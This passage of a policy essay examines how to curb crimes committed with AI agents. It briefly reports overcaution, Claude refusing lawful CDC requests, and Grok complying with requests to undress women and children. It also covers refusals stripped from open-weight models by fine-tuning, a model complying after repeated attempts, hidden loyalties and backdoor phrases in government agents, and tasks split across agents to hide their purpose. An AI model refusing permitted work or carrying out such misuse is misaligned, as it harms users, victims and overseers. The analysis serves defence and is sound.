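Spies and saboteurs may still rent servers or register domains, and a host can occasionally interrupt them. But they can use hijacked computers instead, and a government that backs them can afford to replace many lost servers and domains. Financial pressure is also less effective against people who don't need to profit from the crime.

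Kendall's extortionists fall somewhere in between. They want money, but they don't need a shop, and they receive cryptocurrency in a wallet they control. If Kendall kept his coins at an exchange, the exchange could delay an unusually large transfer to a new wallet by two days, which would give him time to get help. The delay would outlast the extortionists' deadline, though they might then send out the images.

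### Lawful customers who lose service

A company that must pay for its customers' crimes has a reason to reject anyone who looks risky. Suppose a UK bank earns £50 a year from an account, and there is a 1 in 500 chance that its owner will use it to receive an £85,000 scam payment. If the bank owes half the refund, its expected cost is £85, which is more than it earns from the account. It is therefore better off closing the account, even though 499 out of 500 such customers are innocent.

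Account closures in the UK were rising well before the refund duty. Banks closed about 45,000 accounts in 2016–17 and more than 343,000 in 2021–22, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. These totals do not separate criminals from innocent customers, so they can't be used to count mistaken closures. But an innocent customer who loses an account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent.

Hosts are also tempted to act on complaints without checking them, because removing a page is often cheaper than investigating it. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of automated copyright complaints sent mainly to Google. About 4 per cent targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter raised clear doubts about their validity. A dishonest competitor could use an agent to send thousands of plausible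 complaints about a real bicycle shop.

The clearest warning comes from FOSTA, a 2018 American law that reduced websites' protection under Section 230 if they facilitated prostitution or sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its entire personal advertisements section in response. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once. Many sites that carried sex-work advertisements had moved abroad, which made it harder for investigators to obtain evidence from them.

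Sex workers had used some of these sites to find and screen clients. For their report *Erased*, Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf (2020) surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online. About 72 per cent said their finances had become less stable since the law, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were not a random sample, so the percentages may not apply to all sex workers. The survey still shows that some people suffered serious harm under a law that prosecutors hardly used.

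In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) warns that badly designed rules of this kind can give companies broad, unaccountable power. Customers rejected by a bank may never learn why, whereas people convicted in court can appeal. Requiring companies to give reasons and reconsider mistakes would help, and the Digital Services Act already requires hosts to explain most removals. A bank could often delay a suspicious transfer while it investigates and leave the rest of the account working.

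The UK now requires banks to give 90 days' notice and a reason before closing an account opened since late April 2026. The rule has exceptions for suspected crime, because a warning would give a fraudster time to move the money. An honest customer can also get no notice if the bank mistakes him for a fraudster.

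## What still works when the agent runs on open weights or abroad?

A bank can refuse an extortionist's money without knowing which AI model he used, but customer checks and account bans work only if a supplier can withdraw access to the model. Suppose the group that extorted Kendall loses its account with the sales-agent company and looks for an agent that no American company can cut off.

### Own hardware, rented computers and foreign services

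The group could download an open-weight model and run it on a computer at home. No company would then see its requests, ask for its name or close its account. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that running models on local hardware ends misuse detection, enforceable guardrails and checks on end use. The warning concerns weapons of mass destruction, but it applies equally to extortion. The police could still seize the computer, which might hold a full record of the agent's instructions, but they would have to find the group first.

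The group could also run the same model on a computer rented from a cloud company. The developer has no more control than before, but the cloud company has a payment record and can switch the machine off. Some cloud companies run open models and sell access to them, so they can watch for misuse much as a developer can when it hosts its own model. Others rent out only the machine and don't look at what the customer does with it.

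The group could instead use a closed model from a company in a country that ignores foreign police. The group wouldn't have the weights, so it couldn't retrain the model. The company and its government would determine whether the agent refuses extortion and whether anyone keeps logs, and they may care very little about fraud against foreigners.

| Control | Open weights at home | Open weights on rented computers | Closed model served from abroad |
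|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the agent | User can remove it | User can usually remove it | Foreign company decides |
| Monitoring and bans | None | Cloud company, if it looks | Foreign company decides |
| Identity check | None | Cloud company | Foreign company decides |
| Licence for deployers | Hard to enforce | Could bind the cloud company | Could bind only local resellers |
| Records for the police | On the seized computer | Billing and network records | Only with foreign help |
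| Payment controls and protection of victims | Remain | Remain | Remain |

### Why refusal fails too

Building agents to refuse does not solve this problem. Developers teach a model to refuse mostly near the end of training, after it has acquired most of its skills. Anyone with the weights can undo this with a little more training, called fine-tuning, while keeping most of the model's other abilities.

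*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Each model complied with harmful requests after at least one kind, and still kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Researchers had strengthened five of the 21 to resist tampering. The paper also cites a review of such defences. Designers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of retraining, but independent testers have found that even the best withstand only several hundred.

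Kendall's extortionists would not need the skill to retrain a model themselves, because one person can do it and publish the permissive copy for everyone else to download.

### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

Some researchers have instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an offender who removed its refusals would gain little. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter, a keyword list, removed about 8 per cent of the documents, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects. When the researchers retrained the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. Defences added after training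 had failed after less than a tenth as much retraining.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the model's knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the model did no better than an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

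Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as the test domain in *DETER*. They filtered the training text and, at regular intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical documents. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.1 million tokens of retraining to match an unfiltered one, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but it still amounts to only about 15 to 20 novels' worth of text, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the model's original training data.

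These results are hard to reconcile. Filtering alone stopped working after 100,000 tokens of further training in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues found that it still worked after 300 million. The numbers are not directly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a small model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues asked a larger one questions about biology. Still, the two results give little basis for predicting how much further training a leading model would need to acquire the filtered knowledge.

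O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a web search. Adding a second defence helped, but nothing they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information. They also concede that 300 million tokens of retraining is not very much, since an attacker who can manage a short run can manage a longer one. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The harmless research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

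Developers already filter training data for specialised biology models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that confines unwanted knowledge to certain parameters and then deletes those parameters. In a test with Wikipedia articles, this method preserved more useful knowledge than filtering but took more computing power.

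All these methods suit knowledge that is precise and appears in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering is much less effective against general tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. Filtering may eventually make open models much safer in biology, but it is seriously limited as a way to prevent crime. It won't protect Kendall, because extortion requires hardly any rare knowledge. A model that can look up a name and write a persuasive email can do most of what Kendall's extortionists need, and a developer couldn't remove those abilities and still have a product to sell.

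### How far behind are open models?

An offender who replaces a refusing closed model with a permissive open one gives up some capability. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The average gap rose to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier best model. Epoch AI thinks the gap may be underestimated, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

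AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers only skills useful for hacking. It evaluates two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested whole attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only about as far in these attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer of them than short tasks.

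The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar result for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent estimate, which is for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

| Who measured it | Skills | Open models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
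| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The gap AISI measured had narrowed since 2025, which suggested that open models were catching up. Epoch AI's October estimate casts some doubt on this, though it used a different method. AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and CAISI but remained far behind the leading American models.

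As far as refusals and price go, an offender has little reason to stay with a closed model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive work in the joint test. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests but complied after a few repeated attempts. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

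The strongest open models are generally too large for a gaming computer, so most offenders would have to rent machines to run them. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. A group that wants to avoid cloud companies may therefore have to accept a model several months behind the best open one.

A delay postpones a crime only if the crime needs a capability that open models lack. It might give a power company six months to prepare for a new kind of cyberattack. For extortion and most fraud, the delay is probably over, because models that anyone can download already write convincing messages.

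### Using the delay to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, and should use the delay to prepare for it. She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models at any moment and controlling a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so few organisations can build them. But once someone has achieved a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly.

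Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough soil. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute says actual nuclear controls were very costly but partly enforceable, because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Model weights have no such bottleneck once they are public.

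Toner calls the period between the first appearance of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In that time, a government might help power companies rework their security, get new AI tools for finding flaws to defenders first, or require companies that make DNA to screen orders. She says she is not an expert in these fields and offers the measures only as illustrations. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly recommend reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of spread. They think that controlling its spread will become less feasible as more developers appear, and that such controls also obstruct beneficial uses.

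Toner supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new models private for a time. Better forecasts would help too, because people could start preparing sooner. Let *f* be the months of warning before a capability first appears, *g* the months before an open model matches it, and *a* the months that defenders need. If *a* is larger than *f* + *g*, they remain exposed for

*a* − (*f* + *g*) months.

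If hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable equipment but get only six months' warning and a six-month gap, they are exposed for six months. Holding back the open model for another three months would halve that.

Toner acknowledges that this may not work, because several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a way to make models that are already public much more dangerous. Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI gives another reason for doubt in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

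Security fixes can even help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to attack it before the fixes reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers can deliver updates sooner after publishing the code, and browser updates install automatically. Thousands of hospitals with old equipment can't solve the problem so easily. The buffer is therefore most valuable where a few organisations can protect everyone else.

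### What evidence is there of criminal use?

Some of the firmest evidence concerns AI-generated images of child abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse material from the internet, warned that offenders could download everything they needed to generate such images and work offline, where nobody could detect them. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Wisconsin man who had allegedly made such images with Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone can download. Nobody was monitoring the model, but the department said investigators learned of him because Instagram reported his account for distributing the images.

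Security companies have reported more dramatic cases involving text, but they sell protection against the threats they describe. In 2023 SlashNext publicised WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals whose seller said he had built it on the open model GPT-J. In 2025 Cato Networks found newer products under the same name that relied on Mixtral, an open model, and on xAI's commercial model Grok. A criminal product advertised as independent may still depend on a company that can cut it off.

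In August 2025 the security company ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, which used an open-weight OpenAI model. Researchers at New York University had built it as a prototype, so it showed that such software was feasible, but not that criminals were using it.

Nobody can say how common criminal use of open models is. Companies that serve models can count the accounts they ban, but nobody can make a similar count for models run on home computers. Criminals still steal API keys for closed models, which suggests that open models do not work as well for some of them.

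### Clouds, chips and sanctions

The customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud companies would miss Kendall's extortionists, who would spend too little on computing to be checked. AISI's $46 run shows that a spending threshold low enough to catch even a serious hacking attempt would cover almost every customer. Cloud companies would do better to investigate complaints about particular machines and share warnings about customers they have removed.

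Limits on chips have a similar problem. Toner says export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight graphics processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the enormous clusters that train frontier models. Such limits might delay the next powerful open model, but they can't affect one that people have already downloaded and can run on chips they already own.

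Sanctions work best against a foreign company that wants to do business internationally. If the United States sanctioned a company that knowingly served extortionists, American banks and hosting providers could no longer deal with it, and many foreign ones would also refuse in order to protect their own access to dollars. The company might then decide that checking its customers was cheaper than losing those services. A company that sells mainly at home, or takes cryptocurrency, would lose less.

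Software that nobody controls is much harder to sanction. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that runs as software on a public network. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the law did not cover the parts that no one could alter, because they were nobody's property, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling does not settle how courts would treat a model, but copies of a model's weights would likewise stay in circulation after a government punished whoever published them.

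Payment and domain controls don't depend on the model, so they are no more or less effective here than against spammers and fake shops.

### Protecting the target

Controlling access to a model protects people only from offenders who need that model. If an offender switches to another model, its supplier has to start checking and monitoring them from scratch, and there may be no supplier. A control at the point of harm acts on something the crime needs regardless of the model used, such as a victim's data, a weakness in a network or a way to move money.

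To extort Kendall, the group needed his real name, a list of people whose opinion he cared about, and his money. Data brokers could refuse to sell the records that connected his email address to his name, and social networks could hide young people's friend lists by default. An exchange could delay a large transfer to a new wallet. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a service called Take It Down, which creates a digital fingerprint of a sexual image of a minor on the young person's own device. Participating platforms can then look for matching copies and remove them. If Kendall had a copy of the fabricated images, he could use the service to make the threat less frightening, but the group could still email the images to his classmates.

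The same reasoning applies to more serious crimes. A company that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences can stop a terrorist, whichever model helped plan the attack, if the terrorist has to order the DNA. The International Center for Law & Economics expects AI security to become more like fraud prevention, with more effort spent on monitoring and hardening systems than on keeping computing power from adversaries.

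These protections still work when a criminal switches models, but they may fail as models improve. A better agent may find a flaw that a company's defences don't cover, or persuade a victim to ignore a bank's warning. Protecting targets also shifts the burden of crime prevention from a few AI companies to millions of potential victims, many of whom will do nothing until something goes wrong.

### Should governments restrict open release?

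The main argument for restricting open release is that it is permanent. The developer of a closed model can improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights loses these options forever. If someone finds a new way to misuse the model a month later, nobody can recall the copies. Papadatos concludes that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

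But open models have large benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. Researchers can examine the model's inner workings, as some of AISI's own staff do, and businesses can build on it without worrying that the developer will change or discontinue it. The low prices in AISI's tests also put pressure on companies with closed models to charge less. O'Brien and colleagues add that open models keep control of the technology from concentrating in a few companies.

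Defenders use open models too. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, a claim Papadatos considers overstated. One successful defence can't show which side gains more from open models, but a ban on them would have taken a useful tool from Hugging Face.

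An American or British ban on publishing weights would not have prevented the release of leading open models such as GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, which all come from Chinese companies. It would mainly have stopped domestic developers from offering alternatives. Even the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models reportedly does not cover open ones so far.

A narrower rule seems easier to defend. Before publishing weights, a developer would test whether the model, with its refusals removed, gives substantially more help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks than models people can already download. If it does, the developer would delay release while defenders prepare, or publish a version without the dangerous knowledge. This rule would not restrict most open models. It also would not prevent extortion, because a model that could extort Kendall would add little to what people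 can already download.

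## Who checks crimes by licensed companies, verified users and governments?

Many offenders, unlike Kendall's extortionists, don't have to hide who they are. A licensed company, a customer with a genuine passport or a police department can get a capable agent openly and then commit a crime with it. A licence or identity check establishes who a principal is and perhaps what it has done before, but doesn't reliably predict what it will do next. Governments are even harder to control because they may appoint, fund or command the bodies that are supposed to check them.

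### A verified professional

Between April and December 2023, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin attacked several American companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays. Goldberg managed responses to cyberattacks at a security company, and Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. They and a third man from the same industry used BlackCat, a criminal service whose operators took 20 per cent of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. The US Department of Justice announced in December 2025 that Goldberg and Martin had pleaded guilty.

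Nothing in the announcement suggests that they used AI agents. But trusted-access schemes are designed for people with jobs like theirs, and one might have given them a more permissive model than an anonymous criminal could get. Their real names would have helped the police once somebody suspected them. To stop an attack, though, their employers or the model's supplier would have had to confirm that each target had ordered a security test.

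Refusal would help at a later stage of the attack. A security tester may have good reason to break into a network, but not to lock a client's working files and demand money for the key. An agent that conducted the whole attack could recognise the crime when it reached that step. It would have much less evidence of a crime if the men used it only to break in and then ran BlackCat themselves.

### A company whose staff must cooperate

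Large corporate crimes usually need the help of many employees. To sell a diesel car in the United States, Volkswagen needed certification from the Environmental Protection Agency, much like a licence. Its engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold roughly 590,000 cars there with this software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

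In the statement of facts that accompanied its plea, Volkswagen admitted that some engineers had objected in 2006. A supervisor told them to carry on and not to get caught. After university researchers found suspicious emissions on the road in 2014, company staff gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015, an employee helped to end the fraud by ignoring his instructions and telling Californian officials what the software did.

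If obedient coding agents had written Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software, nobody would have objected in 2006, and fewer people could have confessed in 2015. A law-following agent might have refused the work, and no manager could have threatened its career. But it would have had to understand what the code was for, and a manager could have made that harder by asking one agent for the code that detects a test stand and another for the two settings of the pollution controls. The detection code could have seemed innocent by itself, since a car can have a legitimate reason to detect a test stand, such as turning off its stability control.

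The researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. An authority licensing AI deployers could likewise make some of its inspections unannounced.

### A deployer whose product makes the illegal material

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also owned the social network X, so one company was developer, deployer and platform. The company that should have enforced the rules therefore also supplied the tool used to break them. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit posted photographs with Grok. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, often in a public reply to the woman's own post, and Grok frequently complied. Some of the people in the photographs were children.

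The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had previously sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and did not know what each user had asked for. Many of the 3 million images may therefore have been legal, though even a small illegal share would be a very large number of offences.

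| Date in January 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Demanded an urgent explanation from X |
| 8 | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 | X | Limited Grok's image generation on X to paying users |
| 9 | Three US senators | Asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
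| 12 | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation |
| 14 | X | Said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes |
| 26 | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation |

Apple and Google left both apps in their stores that month. They were well placed to act as gatekeepers because X would have struggled to replace either store. But removing X would have cut off a vast number of people who had never asked Grok for an image. Indonesia and Malaysia took the bluntest measure by blocking access, and both restored it within about three weeks.

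Identity checks were irrelevant because it was already clear which company had made the images. X could have banned the users who requested them, but it was slow to stop its own product from generating them. Ofcom opened its formal investigation only after the 11 days covered by the estimate.

The change X announced on 14 January mostly changed what Grok would refuse to do. Refusal could therefore prevent the crime, but xAI had too little reason to insist on it until regulators and the public pressured the company. In February, Reuters reported that Grok still often produced sexualised images for its reporters, even when they said the person in the photograph had not consented.

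### Why is it hard to punish officials?

xAI at least had to answer to governments. When an American official breaks the law, victims can sue and prosecutors can bring charges, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would restrain a government staffed by AI agents. Qualified immunity protects an official from paying damages unless he violated a clearly established right. Federal officers have even more protection, because the Supreme Court has severely limited lawsuits against them for violating the Constitution.

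When a plaintiff does win, the official's employer usually pays, an arrangement called indemnification. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that police officers personally paid only 0.02 per cent of the money plaintiffs received in civil rights cases. Indemnification helps victims, who might otherwise be suing someone with no savings, but it greatly weakens the deterrent to officials.

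An official cannot pass a prison sentence on to an employer. But a president could promise to pardon anyone who carried out an illegal order, though the pardon would cover only federal crimes, not state ones. The president may also have little fear of prosecution, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that former presidents are immune from prosecution for many of their official acts.

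A human subordinate can still refuse. In her dissent in that case, Justice Sotomayor imagined a president ordering Seal Team Six, a navy special forces unit, to assassinate a political rival. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, point out that the soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse whether or not the president was immune. An AI agent currently has no such duty, because the law places duties only on persons. If its developer trained it only to be loyal, its training would also give it no reason to refuse.

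The danger extends to much lower officials. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden retaliates by forging a doctor's order for the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner cannot reach his lawyer until the next day, and the prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him for violating a constitutional right, and the state will probably pay.

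If an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note, the prisoner can't sue the agent, because the civil rights statute covers only a "person". The state has promised to pay for its officials' liabilities, but no official is liable here. The pharmacist is not liable because the agent deceived him. In a state with strong immunity, the prisoner also can't sue the government directly, so he gets nothing.

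A legislature could close much of this gap without changing the agent, by waiving the state's immunity or making a named human answerable for every order an agent gives. The prisoner would then get compensation, but it would not restore his sight, which a refusal by the agent could have saved.

Some abuses would also be hard to prove. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that AI agents at the tax authority could choose the president's opponents for audits without leaving a record of the decision. A taxpayer who suspected this would have little evidence to take to court.

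### Obedient agents and coups

A leader who tries to seize power illegally needs help from soldiers, police officers and civil servants, any of whom may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make many of these people unnecessary. Agents in the army and civil service might be openly loyal to the head of government. Someone at the AI company, or a hacker, might build a secret loyalty into agents that seem to serve the public. A few people might also have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

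Nobody has yet carried out a coup in this way, so the argument rests mainly on how much coups depend on human cooperation. Some recent evidence comes from South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building. The troops did not, and 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law within three hours of the declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

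Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, any of whom could stop it by refusing. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, the probability that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If obedient agents replace 18 of them, the probability rises to 0.9², or 81 per cent.

Real officials influence one another, and a leader can often replace someone who refuses. Many officials have obeyed terrible orders, so human conscience is not a dependable safeguard. But an obedient agent would not provide even the delay that the lawmakers in Seoul used to hold their vote.

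Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI to seize power, and independent auditors to check AI systems for secret loyalties. They also want several bodies to have access to the most powerful systems, so that no small group has them to itself. Shared access would help even if an auditor missed a secret loyalty, because other institutions could resist with comparable systems.

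### Can a government avoid agents that refuse?

A government that wants an obedient agent can buy one from a willing supplier or retrain an open-weight model. It would not need the kind of cover story that the state-linked GTG-1002 hackers needed to get Claude's help.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan rely on Congress to prevent crimes by government AI agents. Government departments need money to buy and run agents, so Congress could fund only those that obey specified laws. Before deploying an agent, a department would have to prove through an approved test that it meets this condition. The requirement would cover agents used for the most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, but might exempt those that write leaflets for national parks.

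Congress can inspect a department's contracts and budgets, so it could enforce such a rule against a government more easily than against Kendall's extortionists, who can download a model without telling anyone. But a president could veto the bill, and a majority loyal to him might never pass it. A leader who had already decided to ignore Congress would ignore the rule too. The rule would therefore help most if Congress passed it well before a crisis. If law-following agents already handled a government's communications and payroll, a leader who wanted to replace them would need time and technical help, and others might notice.

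Who runs the test also matters. A department that tests its own agents will mainly want to know whether they do what it asks. A body that reports to Congress could instead give them realistic illegal orders, such as an instruction to search a citizen's phone without a warrant. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that an agent could pass such a test and still contain a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes it stop following the law. The test is unlikely to include that phrase. Examining how the developer trained the model might reveal the backdoor, and a digital fingerprint of the approved weights would at least show whether anyone changed them after the test.

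Courts can also act before harm occurs by issuing an injunction, which orders someone to do something or stop doing it. This is the preferred remedy for constitutional violations. But O'Keefe and colleagues note that a merely loyal agent would treat an injunction like any other legal risk. Unless the agent obeys court orders, the court still needs someone to discover the violation.

A stricter answer is to ban governments from using agents for dangerous work. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they expect its drawbacks to grow. Agents could make public services faster and cheaper, and a government might need trustworthy AI to supervise private AI systems too complex for people to understand. It might also feel obliged to adopt agents if rival countries did.

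### Who decides what is lawful?

Officials can sometimes make an order look lawful before they give it. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could treat many brutal methods as legal. The department withdrew the opinion in 2004. If an AI agent accepted such opinions as final, it would obey almost any order that came with one, but if it rejected them, it would be putting its own reading of the law above that of an elected government.

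O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that American courts might see a conflict with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments that no conflict exists, but want stronger ones. Asking the agent to predict how a court would rule helps when judges have already decided similar cases, but much less with a secret surveillance programme that no judge has examined.

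Congress could avoid some of these disputes by requiring officials to show legal authority in a form an agent can check. For example, an agent could search a citizen's phone only after verifying a judge's digital signature on a warrant. The agent would not have to decide whether the search was constitutional, and an official could not substitute a memo for the warrant. This would work for powers that already need a court's permission, but not for battlefield decisions, which no court approves in advance.

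An agent may also refuse a legal request. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

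Letting a human official take over any task the agent refuses could limit the damage. The government could then still do whatever the law allows, but a named person would have to do it. That person could object, and a prosecutor could later charge them. This would preserve much of the safeguard that human officials provide now, as long as the government still employs enough people who know how to do the work.

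### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a private company can restrict what a government does with its model. The Department of Defense had used Claude under contract terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

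Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare by itself. It also argued that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic therefore wanted to forbid some things that might be legal, so the dispute was not only about crime. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that his other suppliers had not raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. Many people who dislike mass surveillance would agree that elected officials, not a company, should make military decisions.

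The restrictions were weak in practice. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it might never have known if officials had broken the agreement. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The contract depended on the department's honesty, whereas any refusals trained into the model would have continued to work without Anthropic's help.

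On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

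Anthropic told the court that these penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, whereas its main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. A supplier that depends on other government contractors for much of its income would find it very difficult to resist such pressure.

Hegseth had used two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The results conflict on some points, but the difference between the statutes explains much of the disagreement.

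| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic rejected a contract term |
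| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She pointed out that the official who had called the company an unacceptable threat in a memo emailed Anthropic two days later to say they were "very close" to a deal. The government was also still discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos. Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, but rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

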